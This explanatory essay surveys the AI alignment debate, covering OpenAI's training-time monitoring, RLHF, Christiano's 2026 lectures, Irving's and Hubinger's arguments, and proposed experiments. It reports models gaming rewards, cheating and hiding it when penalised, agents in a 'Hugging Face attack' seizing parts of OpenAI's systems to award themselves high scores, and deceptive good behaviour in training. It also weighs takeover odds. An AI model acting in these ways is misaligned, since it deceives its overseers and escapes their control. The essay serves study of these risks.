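By November the company said it had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training, when it knows least about whether a model is aligned, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Frontier models train without live internet access, and OpenAI tests the training environment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. The company measures monitorability during training and again before deployment, and a model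 must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

These measures can limit the damage a badly trained model does, but they don't supply a better reward for work that nobody can check. They also depend on monitors that OpenAI expects to become less reliable as models improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Altman and Brockman for common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. For the first limit, Altman and Brockman wanted the test to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They left open who would enforce it.

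## How researchers judge the agenda

Christiano helped invent RLHF, and critics have charged that it did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he defended his early work in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers could hardly make progress on harder alignment problems before they had put a basic solution into practice. As for speeding up AI, he thought that RLHF still mattered little to companies' profits, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that developers would soon have adopted RLHF anyway.

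Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT's success had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more of the credit for that success to the chat format and to how easily anyone could try ChatGPT.

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, a small model trained on comparisons did better than a model ten times as large trained only to imitate, which counts against Christiano's claim about imitation. But nobody released an otherwise identical ChatGPT without RLHF, so we can only guess how large RLHF's commercial effect was.

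Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who co-founded the lecture series at which Christiano spoke in 2026, agrees with Habryka about RLHF's effect. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Hinton told a group of journalists that RLHF made the public release of chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. Christiano told the same group that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point". He said it was unclear which alternatives would work, or when.

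### Models that want high scores

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the lectures and a summary by 80,000 Hours. According to the summary, current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and penalties sometimes teach these models to cheat more cleverly.

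El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports Christiano's argument that training gives a high reward for good results, which encourages models to cheat and to hide it. His main example was the Hugging Face attack. By his account, the agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's internal systems within a week and were awarding themselves high scores.

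He asked what would happen if the same failure occurred with the AI systems of 2028. They might come to see people as the main threat to their scores, and would prefer that people were distracted or that someone had tampered with the things people rely on. The 80,000 Hours summary names two steps the Hugging Face agents did not take: treating people as obstacles and trying to take over completely.

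In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, penalizing a model for openly stated cheating taught it to keep quiet about the cheating, which supports the claim about penalties. The Hugging Face attack gives weaker support to the claim about training, because METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI had trained the agents. Christiano's extrapolation from agents that falsify scores to agents that overthrow governments is a forecast.

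According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano also said that nobody had yet shown two of the current safeguards to be effective: using weaker models to supervise stronger ones and monitoring chains of thought.

He thought the chance of an AI takeover was about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped for much better odds but thought the risk would stay "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. He had no quantitative model and called any such number a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three.

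Antena 3 contrasts Christiano's view with that of Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author who sees no credible way for humanity to die out in the near term, though he thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. They are partly talking about different events, since the AI takeover Christiano describes would not necessarily kill everyone.

### Irving on what nobody has proved

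Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that none of the oversight methods in use "definitely work at scale". His test would be to write down a mathematical model of an AI system with superhuman heuristics, then try to prove that an oversight method would still reward the right behaviour. Nobody can yet do this, even in a toy setting.

Experiments on today's models can't show who would win a long debate between much more capable ones, because today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns. Irving expects obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find, to affect amplification and Constitutional AI as well as debate. He thinks there is a good chance, though not a certainty, that developers will face this problem once models do work that people can't reliably supervise.

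In 2018 or 2019 he disagreed with Amodei, who expected good behaviour to generalise as models grew, and he still disagrees with the AI companies on this point. He said the companies' difficulty lies in the order in which they must build models. A perfectly aligned superintelligence could safely supervise the training of its earlier versions, but developers have to start with the earlier versions and hope that each one guides the next well.

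Later experiments partly support both Irving and Amodei. Owain Evans and other researchers trained a model to write code with undisclosed security holes, and it began to express admiration for dictators. Irving said that OpenAI had since found the reverse effect, in which training on good behaviour in some areas improved behaviour in others. Traits do seem to be linked, as Amodei's view requires, but the effects of a small amount of bad training can spread just as those of a small amount of good training do. Irving added that heavy optimisation can disturb these links. In one study at AISI, training models to be consistent accidentally made their reasoning harder to read.

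### The human-level researcher

Leike has responded to the lack of a proof by arguing that people need only align a system about as capable as a human researcher, which is an easier target, and then let it work on the alignment problems that follow. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) calls this a very good plan but says people still need to work on the hard problems themselves. He adapted the post from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, and Leike was among those who commented on it.

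Hubinger gave four reasons. Automation will arrive gradually, so people may still be doing much of the research when the hard problems appear. The automated researcher has to be aligned too, and that may mean solving some of those problems first. People who have never worked on the problems won't know what to ask of the automated researcher or how to judge what it produces. And if companies are racing, there may not be enough time to do everything at the end.

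The second of these, the need to align the automated researcher, challenges Leike most directly. Whether a human-level researcher is easy to align depends on whether models become good enough to do the research before they can fool the people checking them.

Hubinger does think that most current models are fairly well aligned. He argues that they provide little evidence about later ones, because people can still read what a model did, decide whether it was acceptable and fix the training if it wasn't. With a system smarter than its overseers, nobody has a correct verdict to start from. He also asked how a model could acquire bad aims despite good feedback:

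| Source of misalignment | Hubinger's chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5%, since such models have continued to behave as predictors |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a harmful persona | 10–15% | It has happened, but so far in forms that are easy to detect |
| Long reinforcement learning on tasks such as running a business | 20–25% | Developers have hardly begun such training, and it worries him most |

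An AI system trained to make a business profitable over the long run earns reward for gathering money and influence. If it develops lasting goals of its own, it has a reason to protect them by behaving well in training. It would then earn as much reward as an honest system, so further training on results would not correct its goals.

Hubinger's claim that people can still understand what models do by reviewing it directly is the part of this argument most likely to become outdated. He acknowledged that some transcripts were so long that reviewers needed AI help, but attributed this to the amount of material. The records of the Hugging Face attack, eight months later, mostly fit that description. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon become extremely hard for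 people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review AI.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky co-wrote, gave a reason to doubt that AI would stay at human level for long. Within a year, Go AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. If AI's research ability rose as abruptly, developers would have little time to use a trustworthy human-level AI researcher before they had a far more capable system. However, Go is a narrow game with an exact score, and Hubinger expects research to be automated gradually.

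### Whether current methods are enough

Quintin Pope took the most optimistic position. In a debate with Liron Shapira in October 2023, he said that alignment "has been basically solved". He had argued in his essays that human evolution, which pessimists often cite, is no evidence that alignment will suddenly fail as AI becomes more capable. The debate took place before reasoning models and the incidents of 2026.

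Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, makes a narrower argument for optimism. He expects developers to train models mostly on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month. Taking over the world would take longer, he argues, so training will never reward it. Irving thinks this is a mistake, because a long plan can be made up of short tasks. A model that has learned to do week-long tasks and correct its mistakes, he says, could spend one week writing a plan that takes years, then carry it out a week at a time.

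Hubinger doubts that current methods are enough for the hard version of alignment but is confident about an easy version, in which developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can readily detect. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that developers and governments will fail at even the easy version unless they take the risk of extinction more seriously. This objection is to how the companies behave, so better oversight methods would not address it.

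### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Yudkowsky and Irving debated for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky proposed that aligning superintelligence is beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They went on to discuss how Resolution might make a difference, and then scalable oversight at length.

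Yudkowsky's opening claim was about institutions, so it could be true even if a technical solution exists. *The Problem* addresses methods more bluntly, and predicts that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would cause human extinction. Irving thinks the companies' present methods could work, but knows of no strong argument that they will.

Irving's optimism rests more on what researchers might still find. In 2025, he, Buhl and their colleagues at AISI wrote that debate as a training method would solve outer alignment if researchers could add a guarantee that training explores enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Nobody had supplied any of these in full by the time of the debate. Yudkowsky and Irving therefore disagree more about whether anyone can build the missing parts in time than about what exists today, where their views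 are closer than Irving's raised hand suggests.

### What an experiment could settle

Several of these disputes concern things researchers can measure. They can count how many turns of debate each new model sustains before its accuracy falls. They can penalise cheating in training and check, with a test hidden from the model, whether the model cheats less or only conceals its cheating better. They can also run the sandwiching test that Bowkis and colleagues suggested for alignment research, which would be directly relevant to Leike's plan.

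Generalisation beyond human ability is harder to test, because the superhuman systems it concerns don't exist. Hubinger recommends model organisms, which Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* compares to the fruit flies used in biology. Researchers make a model misaligned in a known way, then see whether their methods detect or correct the misalignment. Irving favours small experiments, each designed around one expected obstacle. Either kind of experiment could show that a method fails, but success would be less informative, because a superhuman system might fail in a way the researchers hadn't built into the experiment.

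More data would not settle the disagreement over how much confidence is enough. A method that failed 1 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests (0.99³⁰⁰). If a method passed them all, a company could reasonably release a chatbot on that evidence. Irving would object that the tests all come from below human level, and that one failure may be irreversible if the system is able to escape control. Two people could also both accept Christiano's figure of 15 per cent over three years and still disagree about whether to carry on.

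The standard also depends on how much slower and more expensive a safe method can acceptably be. In 2018 Christiano thought that making AI even ten times slower would almost certainly be fatal to his approach, because competitors would not use it. Irving now thinks that the alignment methods that work may well be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He suggested that developers might be able to use a method that was two to ten times slower during a temporary pause. When asked about timing, he said they should slow down now.
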